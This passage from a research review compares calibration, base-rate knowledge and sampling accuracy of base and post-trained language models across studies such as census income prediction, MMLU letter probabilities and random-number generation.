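| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
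| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows how discrimination can transfer to a new task without calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model separated the sums it could do from those it couldn't even better than it sorted trivia questions. Its Brier score was still poor because the predictions were at the wrong level. On LAMBADA it gave low predictions to almost everything. (The Brier scores for GSM8K look better than they should, since the model failed most of these problems and a low prediction was usually safe.)

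The predictions also changed with the information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is for models in general rather than whether the model itself can answer it. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 46% to 48% on the questions it alone got right, and 41% on those only the other got right. So P(IK) depends partly on what the particular model can answer, but not much.

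They also swapped the training data, teaching each model to predict the other's successes. Model B learned to predict its own successes better than model A learned to predict them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models learned to predict model A's successes equally well. This is a rare early case in which researchers gave two different base models the same finetuning, and the choice of base model had a small and inconsistent effect.

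### One temperature for a preference-trained model

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models that they had made from the same base models with RLHF, a form of preference training. These post-trained models were badly overconfident. The researchers then changed the temperature T, a number that divides the network's scores before the softmax step. The effect on each option is

new p(option) ∝ p(option)^(1/T)

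A temperature above 1 brings the options' probabilities closer together but keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. For example, a temperature of 2.5 changes probabilities of 97% and 3% to about 80% and 20%.

The same temperature, 2.5, largely repaired calibration on three different evaluations. This matters because a user facing new questions wouldn't know which temperature to apply if each evaluation needed its own. It also suggests that the training had exaggerated the models' confidence fairly uniformly and left most of the underlying information intact. But this was a brief side experiment on one training recipe, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can fix.

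### Recent base models

All of these results are now history, since they come from models much weaker than current ones. The newer evidence mostly agrees that base models can be well calibrated, though it gives less support to the idea that size is what matters. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration at nearly every size in short free-text answers. The letter probabilities that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured on MMLU point the same way:

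| Base model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.103 |

The larger models are much more accurate but hardly better calibrated, and in the Gemma family the larger one is worse.

These errors look smaller than they would in many other papers because they are averaged over all four options, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 80% and that option is right 70% of the time, a gap of 10 points. The other three options get 6.7% each and are each right 10% of the time, a gap of 3.3 points. The average error over the four options is 0.05, half the error for the chosen option alone. Kadavath and colleagues calculated ECE from the chosen option only, so their numbers aren't directly comparable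 with these.

Depending on the prompt, base models can also put most of their probability on something other than the answer letters. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tried four prompts on base and post-trained models. With a prompt that opened with detailed instructions, the post-trained models without special reasoning training put 99% of their probability on the four answer letters, and the base models only 24%. With a plain question-and-answer layout, the figures were 36% for the post-trained models and 59% for the base models. The researchers used the detailed prompt for all models because it worked best on average. They then rescaled the letter probabilities to sum to 1, so the base models' measured confidence often came from a small share of their total probability.

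One benchmark excluded the base version of Gemma 3 27B because none of the answer letters appeared among its 20 most probable next tokens under any of the four prompts. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got 73% accuracy on MMLU from the same base model, so the failure is much more likely to come from the benchmark's set-up than from an inability to answer the questions.

In some cases, base models were poorly calibrated and post-training helped. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests by what the user wants, without giving them any solved examples. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B had a calibration error of 0.173, against 0.066 for the post-trained version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the errors were 0.396 and 0.329. The post-trained model was better calibrated in three of eight pairs and worse in the other five. The paper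 used an approximate measure of confidence in free text, which may account for part of the error. Still, good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks.

### Facts in whole sentences

The choice of measure matters even more when models don't answer by choosing a letter. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compared 29 models with 109 million to 12 billion parameters on 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. Ten were base models that predict the next token, eleven were newer post-trained models, and eight were models like BERT that fill in hidden words.

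For each fact, the researchers wrote one sentence per candidate answer, for example "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They computed the probability of each whole sentence and rescaled these to sum to 1. The result gave them six measures of confidence:

- the share of the most probable answer
- its lead over the runner-up
- the average share of the final answer over five paraphrases, counting zero whenever a paraphrase led to a different answer (two versions)
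- the fraction of the five paraphrases that led to the final answer (two versions)

One version picks the most common answer among the five paraphrases as its final answer, and the other picks the answer with the lowest confidence. The table shows the calibration errors of some of the base models, measured with bins of equal size.

| Base model | Accuracy | Top share | Lead over runner-up | Average, most common answer | Average, least confident answer |
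|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (137M) | 13% | 0.295 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 25% | 0.240 | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| OPT 6.7B | 43% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 2B | 50% | 0.113 | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.081 | 0.042 |

By the simplest measure, the top share, all of these base models were overconfident. The theory is about a model's replies to questions, so this result doesn't refute it. The models were tested on standalone sentences, such as one about Balach Marri, whose probability also depends on how often people write about Afghanistan or Iran.

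The top answer's lead over the runner-up has a lower error here because it lowers confidences that were too high, but it isn't the probability of being right. If a perfectly calibrated model gave three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the lead would be 30%, although the top answer would be right 60% of the time.

The last column has a similar problem. Suppose four paraphrases favour Afghanistan with 80% confidence and the fifth favours Iran with 40%. The rule picks Iran and gives it a confidence of 0.4 / 5 = 8%. Iran is probably wrong, so the low confidence looks well calibrated, but a user would prefer Afghanistan. When the most common answer was used instead, averaging over paraphrases still helped the smaller models a lot, but it did not help Gemma 7B.

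Larger models had lower calibration errors in this study, but they were also more accurate. When a model is overconfident, getting more answers right brings its accuracy closer to its confidence, even if its probabilities are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kissling and colleagues suspect that most of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy.

The error also depends on the test set. On another set of factual sentences with only four options per question, OPT 6.7B had a top-share error of 0.323, about twice its error in the table, although it got slightly more questions right. Kissling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of options. When they cut the first test down to five options, models with similar accuracy had similar errors on both tests.

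The models that fill in hidden words did worst. RoBERTa's smaller version had a top-share error of 0.482, whereas Desai and Durrett measured about 0.02 on their familiar tasks after finetuning RoBERTa. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and such models have no true probability for a whole sentence. But they suggest that the good calibration reported in 2020 depended heavily on the labelled examples.

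### Low error without useful confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured P(True) in their six base models, asking about each of the four MMLU options in turn. Gemma 3 4B was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Exactly one option in four is right, so a program that always answered 25% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. By this score, Gemma's judgments were no more useful than that constant. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar calibration error, 0.027, but a Brier score of 0.099, which is possible only if its P(True) separates right options from wrong ones fairly well.

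Gemma 3 4B had some relevant knowledge, because it picked the right letter for 49% of the questions. But that knowledge didn't carry over to the true-or-false format or to written percentages. The base model's calibration error with written percentages was 0.46.

Words of confidence are just as loosely related to the probabilities. Kissling and colleagues inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual sentences and tested Gemma 3 4B and 12B before and after post-training. "Possibly" reduced overconfidence in both versions, as it should, but "certainly" also reduced it in the post-trained ones. Percentages were more disruptive. When the sentences began with "I'm 25% confident that", the base model Gemma 7B picked the right answer 15 percentage points less often.

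## Whether models know how often things happen in the world

An exam question has one right answer, so a model that learns more should become more confident. That isn't true when cases that look the same can have different outcomes, as with income in the census example. If 40% of people with identical records earn more than $50,000, the right probability that any one of them does is 40%.

To answer 40%, a model has to know a base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a population. The model must supply this rate itself, unlike in tests where the prompt states a rate and the model draws samples from it. A model may not be able to learn base rates by predicting text, because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen.

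### Why mentions in text differ from real rates

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. But in about a trillion words of web text from around that year, phrases such as "plane crash" appeared 603,933 times, while the matching phrases for motorcycles appeared 269,158 times. Motorcycle crashes were about 1,200 times as common but got less than half as many mentions. In the same text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed".

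Writers leave out what readers already know and dwell on what interests them. But some text indirectly reveals what is normal, as when "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. Statistical reports also state rates outright, so a model could know a rate without inferring it from how often something is mentioned.

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) looked for reporting bias in GPT-2 XL, a base model, and in versions of BERT and RoBERTa without finetuning. They compared the probabilities of verbs after phrases such as "The person is" with how often each event happens in a person's lifetime. Raw web counts had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.94 from the real frequencies, compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models overestimated how often rare events such as dying happen even more than the web counts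 did.

This is weak evidence that the models didn't know the rates, because the word after "The person is" depends on what people write, so even a perfect predictor of text would fail the test. Later results were more encouraging. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the much larger pretrained models PaLM and GPT-3 could partly overcome reporting bias on questions about the typical colours of objects. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) found that online text connects Hispanic people with tuberculosis much less often than the real prevalence would suggest. GPT-4, a post-trained model, gave an estimate clearly higher than the share of mentions, so it wasn't just reproducing how often the words appear together.

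### Census records as a test

The income example from the US census comes from a larger 2024 study, in which Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models: eight base models, their eight post-trained versions, and GPT-4o mini, which is also post-trained. In five tasks, the models predicted a person's income, employment, change of address, commuting time and public health coverage. The facts in the prompt weren't enough to answer any of these with certainty. On the income task, even XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, was right only 82% of the time after training on 1.5 million census records.

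Each prompt said that the person was a US resident who took part in a survey in 2018, because a score that matches one population generally won't match another. It then listed facts about the person and asked a question with two lettered options. For income, the risk score was

r = P(letter for "above $50,000") / [P(letter for "above $50,000") + P(letter for "below $50,000")]

The researchers averaged r over both orders of the options, since models can favour one letter. In a second version of the test, they asked for the probability as a number, began the answer with "0." and let the model fill in the digits. The table shows some results for income.

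| Model | ECE, letters | AUROC, letters | ECE, number | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, post-trained | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, post-trained | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
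| GPT-4o mini, post-trained | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, trained on census data | 0.00 | 0.90 | – | – |

With lettered options, base and post-trained models had similar errors on this task for opposite reasons. The base models' scores were mostly close to 50%, while the post-trained models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and the post-trained version was overconfident by 22.

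The contrast persisted when the researchers first gave both versions of Mixtral 8x7B only each person's birthplace and race, then added facts two at a time. With more facts, both versions became more confident, as they should. But the standard deviation of the base model's scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, compared with 0.16 to 0.41 for the post-trained version.

Scores near 50% make the calibration error hard to interpret. About 37% of the people in the income test earned more than $50,000, so a program that always answered 50% would have a calibration error of 0.13. No language model had a lower error with lettered options, yet the larger models' AUROC shows that they were far better than such a program at separating higher earners from the rest. The base version of Gemma 2B had an error of only 0.01 on employment, where the outcomes split 54% to 46%, but its AUROC was 0.63, so it distinguished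 employed people from the rest poorly.

Cruz and colleagues conclude that post-training generally worsens the calibration of letter probabilities and improves that of written numbers. Across the five tasks, the post-trained version had the higher letter error in 29 of 40 comparisons and the lower number error in 25, with two ties. These results support a tendency, but the exceptions can be large. For example, post-training cut the letter error of Llama 3 8B on public health coverage from 0.41 to 0.11.

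Some errors differed by race. The post-trained Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents income scores that were 17 points lower on average than those of Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. Most other models had smaller gaps, and in some base models the gap was reversed. Scores that all fall within a narrow range could produce this reversal by themselves, because they would be too high for every low-income group and too low for every high-income one.

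*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found a similar split between ranking and calibration when it used language models to predict voters' race. Various models ranked members of each racial group ahead of non-members at least as well as a standard method that uses census tables. But in Florida, the token probabilities of GPT-4o (which is post-trained, despite the paper's title) were overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.16 against 0.10 for the standard method. A simple classifier trained on a language model's labels, without any human ones, had a calibration error of only 0.03, so the labels contained enough information for good probabilities.

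### A broader benchmark with a harsher verdict

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models know about whole populations. It used ten US data sources, including the census, health and drug-use surveys, and statistics on household finances and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model had to give the distribution of one variable for each value of another, such as occupation by sex. Another 94 tasks covered yes-or-no outcomes in groups defined by two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

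In one prompt, the researchers asked the model about a person: "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" They rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to 1 and averaged them over different orders of the options. In another prompt, they asked for the probability itself and gave 22 options, which were 0%, 100% and the five-point ranges in between. They then took the option the model found most probable.

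The score compares the model's error with that of a baseline that requires no knowledge:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D(model) / D(baseline))

Here D is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each answer, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size. One baseline gives every answer the same probability. The 94 yes-or-no tasks also have a baseline that always gives the more common answer 100%, and the score uses whichever baseline is closer to the true probabilities.

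This makes the test strict for rare outcomes. If the true rate is 10%, the baseline of always answering "no" is off by only 10 points, so an estimate of 15% scores 50 and an estimate of 20% scores zero. If the true rate is 25%, both baselines are off by 25 points, and a five-point error scores 80.

The main results are for post-trained models. Among those with public weights, the best averages were:

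| Prompt | 75 simpler tasks | 94 tasks with several characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a person | 22 | 17 |
| Question about the probability | 41 | 33 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on a subset of 63 tasks, but still not well. Giving every group the population's overall rate would have scored 46 on average, and if that had been the zero point, all the models would have scored close to zero. This baseline is demanding because it uses the true overall rate from the survey. Its high score suggests that the models often misjudged the overall level, not just the differences between groups.

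Looking things up does not always fix a low score. On 11 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored zero both with and without web search. Two of those tasks concern health insurance. Most Americans have it, so answering "yes" for everybody is already close to the truth, and small errors are enough to bring the score to zero.

Plečko and colleagues also tested the base versions of five of the models on the 94 harder tasks, and all five did poorly. Each post-trained model scored at least as high overall as its base version, though post-training lowered the score on some tasks, mainly for DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 3 27B.

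This seems to contradict the census study, where post-training usually made letter probabilities less accurate. The scoring may account for much of the difference. A base model that answers about 50% for everyone scores near zero by definition. Post-training can't lower that score, however overconfident the model becomes, but it can raise it on tasks where more extreme answers happen to be closer to the truth. The two studies also used different models and outcomes, which may also contribute to the difference.

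### Conditional probabilities and priors

Other researchers have used models' estimates in place of missing data. They mostly use post-trained models, because their methods rely on asking for probabilities in words.

Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 how strongly an input and a label go together. In one dataset, people saw a word and gave the first word that came to mind. For "shove", 94% answered "push", which made up only 0.05% of all answers in the experiment. The strength of the association is the logarithm of the ratio between the conditional probability and the base rate:

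ln(0.94 / 0.0005) ≈ 7.5

The researchers compared the estimates with the human data using rank correlation, where 1 means that both rank the items in the same order. For the conditional probabilities alone, Claude's best correlations were 0.45 on word associations, 0.27 on emotions in Reddit comments and 0.80 on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

They then combined these estimates with Claude's estimates of the base rates. For word associations, the resulting strength estimates correlated with the true values at 0.70. Replacing only the estimated base rates with the real ones raised the correlation to 0.88. On the emotion data it rose from 0.57 to 0.65, and on the sentence judgments, which have only three labels, it hardly changed. Base rates were therefore the main weakness on two of the three datasets. But these base rates were unusually obscure, since very little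 text records how often people answer "push" in a word-association experiment.

Random variation between replies explains only part of the errors. Woodrow and Piech asked ten times for the conditional probabilities of 50 word pairs. The runs had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the human data, so averaging more replies would not have helped much.

In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a ChatGPT model for priors for how age, sex, cholesterol and three other variables affect the risk of heart disease. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what an analyst believes about a quantity before seeing the data. Each model had to propose a moderately informative set of priors and a wider, more cautious set.

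In the moderately informative sets, all three models got the direction of every effect right. They were worse at estimating the sizes of the effects and their own uncertainty. Each model assigned 60% or 65% confidence to its narrower set. For Claude and Gemini, that set fitted the data worse than the wider one, with an average divergence of 2.15 against 1.07 for Claude and 4.04 against 1.55 for Gemini. ChatGPT's wider set was so wide that it fitted even worse than its narrower one.

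A prior that doesn't match one dataset isn't necessarily wrong. All three models' priors gave age a much stronger effect than it had in these data, and it is well established that the risk of heart disease rises with age. A model may have learned a sound general fact that doesn't hold in a particular sample. The same problem arises whenever a prompt leaves the population unclear.

### Knowing the order but not the rate

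Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they measure different things. Suppose an outcome has true rates of 5%, 10% and 15% in three equally large groups, and a model estimates 20%, 25% and 30%. The model has the order of the groups and the differences between them right, so any measure of ranking gives it a perfect score. The population benchmark gives it zero, because answering "no" for everyone would be closer to the true rates.

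The favourable results are mostly about ranking or direction. Models could tell which people were more likely to have high incomes and which factors raise the risk of heart disease. The unfavourable results are about the actual percentages. Both sets of results would make sense if models can often identify which groups have higher rates but estimate those rates inaccurately.

If so, a small amount of real data should help, and there is some evidence that it does. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used regressions to adjust the opinion distributions that models, including the post-trained Claude, stated for demographic groups. The adjustment brought the distributions closer to the survey results for 68% to 78% of groups, depending on the survey. Few of the differences for individual groups were statistically significant, since each group had only four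 to six examples.

The wording of the question also matters. "Has this person used marijuana?" can be answered with a best guess, which for a 16-year-old may be a confident "no" even if the model has learned the exact rate. Asking for the probability removes the ambiguity between a best guess and a rate. It also produced better scores in the population benchmark and lower errors for most post-trained models in the census study.

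Better wording doesn't make a model well calibrated on every topic, though. GPT-4o mini's written probabilities had a calibration error of 0.05 on income but 0.23 on employment and 0.22 on changes of address. A user who tested only income would have had no sign of the larger errors on the other two.

### What calibrated answers imply about base rates

A base model can be calibrated about its answers without knowing a base rate. Asked what percentage of US adults have diabetes, it might spread its probability over twenty different figures, with a probability of 10% on the most likely one. If, across many such questions, the top answers given a probability of 10% are right 10% of the time, those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The low probability is useful because it shows that the answer is uncertain, but the user still doesn't learn how common diabetes is.

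For questions about individuals, by contrast, the probability of "yes" should equal the base rate. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would predict this if the pretraining text described people like those in the survey, with outcomes in the same proportions. Reporting bias is a good reason to doubt that it does. Nearly all the base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments were well calibrated on short answers to trivia and maths questions, but none of the eight base models in the census study had a letter error below 0.14 on income.

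Correcting the proportions in a small body of text may not be enough either. Plečko and colleagues generated 2,500 short life stories from each of two surveys, with facts that matched real respondents. They then finetuned post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories, keeping the next-token objective. On the drug-use survey, scores for questions about probabilities rose on 6 of 10 simpler tasks for Llama and 3 of 10 for Mistral, but on none of the 33 harder ones. Results on the health survey were mixed. A few thousand stories contain few examples of any rare behaviour in a narrow group, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a base model could learn rates from a much larger representative corpus.

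A base model can have the relevant knowledge even when its letter probabilities are poor. When Cruz and colleagues asked the base version of Mixtral 8x7B for a number instead of a letter, its error on income fell from 0.17 to 0.07. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the same change raised the error from 0.20 to 0.36. Because performance was inconsistent, Cruz and colleagues suggest that users may always need a small amount of labelled data to check whether a model's estimates are reliable.

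## Stating a distribution and drawing from it

A model that misjudges how many Americans have diabetes may not have learned the figure. That can't explain an error when the prompt gives the distribution, for example by stating that a coin lands on heads 30% of the time. Researchers can then test separately whether the model understands the distribution and whether its outputs follow it.

The usual measure of error is the total variation (TV) distance. For a target distribution q and a model's distribution p over the same outcomes, it is

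TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to other outcomes to make the two distributions match. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If a coin should land on heads 30% of the time and the model produces heads 80% of the time, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

### Reading a distribution from a prompt

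*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) gave six post-trained models tables of how often each outcome had occurred and asked for the most common one. With 12 possible outcomes, Llama 3.3 70B was always right and Llama 3.1 8B was right 59% of the time. With 54 outcomes, the larger model was right 97% of the time and the smaller one 21%. The models did much worse when the prompt listed the raw observations instead, because they lost count as the list grew. Their performance also changed when the researchers swapped the labels on the counts, although the arithmetic stayed the same.

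Tests of understanding rarely include base models, partly because they don't reliably follow instructions. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It reports the probabilities that models give to "heads" and "tails" after openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. When the prompt also stated that the coin lands on heads X% of the time, the base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever X was. The post-trained versions did somewhat better, mainly when X was close to 0 or 100.

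This agrees with Laubrock's experiment, in which the base models' judgments shifted less than the stated percentages implied. Post-training seems to make a stated probability affect models' judgments more, though not always by the right amount.

Probability words are harder to test because "likely" has no exact value. Kissling and colleagues included base models in their experiment with "possibly" and "certainly", but it could only show whether each word moved confidence in the right direction, not whether a model treats "likely" as 60% or 80%.

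### Inferring a coin's bias from its flips

Base models responded much better to examples than to a stated percentage. Gupta and colleagues replaced the percentage with a series of coin flips, such as "heads, then on tails, then on tails", and measured the models' probabilities for the next flip.

Bayes' rule gives the right answer here. An observer's initial belief can be expressed as α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails. After k heads in n real flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

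(α + k) / (α + β + n)

Suppose an observer starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 7 heads and 3 tails, and so expects heads 70% of the time. After 20 flips with 4 heads, the estimate is 11/30, or about 37%. The observer has updated correctly, but the initial bias keeps the estimate well above the 20% in the data.

The base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. Three example flips brought their probabilities much closer to the coin's true bias, though a gap remained even after 100. In the Pythia family of base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was mostly worse at using the examples than the smaller ones.

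Gupta and colleagues also tried a coin that changed partway through, landing on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. The models adapted faster than the formula predicts. A modified rule that shrinks α and β slightly before each new flip matched their behavior better. If it multiplies them by 0.9 each time, a flip from ten steps ago counts only 35% as much as the latest one. Discounting old flips helps when the coin might change, but it throws away useful evidence if the coin stays the same.

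*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found larger deviations in seven post-trained models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models saw 100 flips, one at a time, and predicted the next flip after each. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

Samanta and colleagues interpret the extreme values as overconfidence, but the wording of the prompt could also explain them. They asked the models to "Predict the next flip", so a larger model might estimate the bias correctly and still put nearly all its probability on its best guess.

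### Random numbers and games

The case for using base models is strongest when the task requires unpredictable output. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's post-trained version and three versions made with Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe, each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were not perfectly uniform, and 7 was already the most common. The post-trained models' answers deviated from uniform about ten times as much or more, by a chi-squared measure, and were heavily skewed toward 7. Meta's post-trained version answered 7 most of the time.

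When the models produced ten numbers in one reply, the post-trained models' numbers looked more uniform. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four post-trained models had overall frequencies closer to uniform than the base model's. They achieved this partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for every post-trained model.

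West and Potts then tested the models in games where a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, a computer opponent used the model's probabilities to play the move that beats the model's most likely choice. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
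|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised finetuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The base models did best in all four columns, although the opponent could exploit them too. Supervised finetuning alone usually hurt performance less than the longer recipes did. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models did not show this pattern consistently.

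All of this evidence comes from one family of base models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compared 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, computing the probability of every possible answer to avoid sampling noise. The post-trained model was further from uniform in all 15 pairs. The table shows the total variation (TV) distance from uniform for a random integer from 1 to 30, where the maximum possible is 0.967.

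| Model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 |

Post-training could change which number a model favoured. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 17.8%, while the post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99.3%. Base models already tended to avoid the first and last numbers, choosing them 30% to 60% as often as a typical number in between, and post-trained models almost never chose them. Only the post-trained models avoided round numbers.

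The two versions of each model received different prompts. The base models saw two solved examples, while the post-trained models received the request in their chat format with the start of the answer filled in. This difference could affect the size of the gap, but is unlikely to explain why Gemma 3 4B gives 17 every time.

A model that spread its probability widely regardless of the request would still do well on uniform targets. Gupta and colleagues found that a stated coin bias had little effect on base models, so a fair comparison also needs uneven targets.

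### Sampling error at each stage of post-training

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran such a comparison with a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and three distributions over five options, one uniform and two uneven. They took 200 independent draws for each target and measured the TV distance.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
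|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A perfect sampler would average a distance of about 0.04 here, because of random variation in 200 draws. The base models were therefore still inaccurate, though better than the post-trained ones, and all three did poorly on both uneven five-option targets. The base models' average advantage also didn't hold for every target: on the 70/30 choice, the post-trained Llama beat its base version, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15.

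Jang and colleagues then tested OLMo-2 at each stage of training, using checkpoints released by its developers. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised finetuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures don't show how much any one stage would increase the distance by itself. But preference training can't be the only cause, because the distance had already grown after supervised finetuning. The post-trained Mistral model also sampled much worse than its base version, and its developers describe its finetuning as supervised only.

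Additional training alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, a Qwen2.5 base model pretrained on trillions more tokens, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203.

Jang and colleagues also tested models with weights θ + ατ, where θ is the base model's weights and τ is the change that finetuning made to them. They used the same prompt throughout. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 (the base model) to 0.459 at α = 1 (the released post-trained model) and 0.519 at α = 1.25, which exaggerates the finetuning. This is good evidence that the change in weights causes the error. However, the distance at α = 1 is lower than the 0.54 in the table, so differences between the prompts may have contributed to the original gap.

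*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a newer model built for step-by-step reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, OLMo-3 7B Think gave one digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 69%. Its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

### Knowing the distribution and missing it anyway

Post-trained models may make these errors even when they understand the request. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 replies. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so the stated numbers affected its choice. Across the five targets, eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time gave average distances of 0.43 to 0.52. When they asked the model to write out the probabilities or a list of sample outcomes, the distance was 0.03.

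A model can easily state a 70/30 split when the prompt contains those numbers. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to describe how the public had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys, without the results in the prompt. Its descriptions had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it instead answered as 100 different people with specified characteristics, the combined answers had a distance of 0.46. GPT-4o therefore had some information about the distribution of opinion that its simulated answers failed to reproduce.

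A small model can fail more dramatically. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a post-trained model, that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, so the TV distance was

½ × (|0.678 − 0.005| + |0.322 − 0.995|) = 0.673

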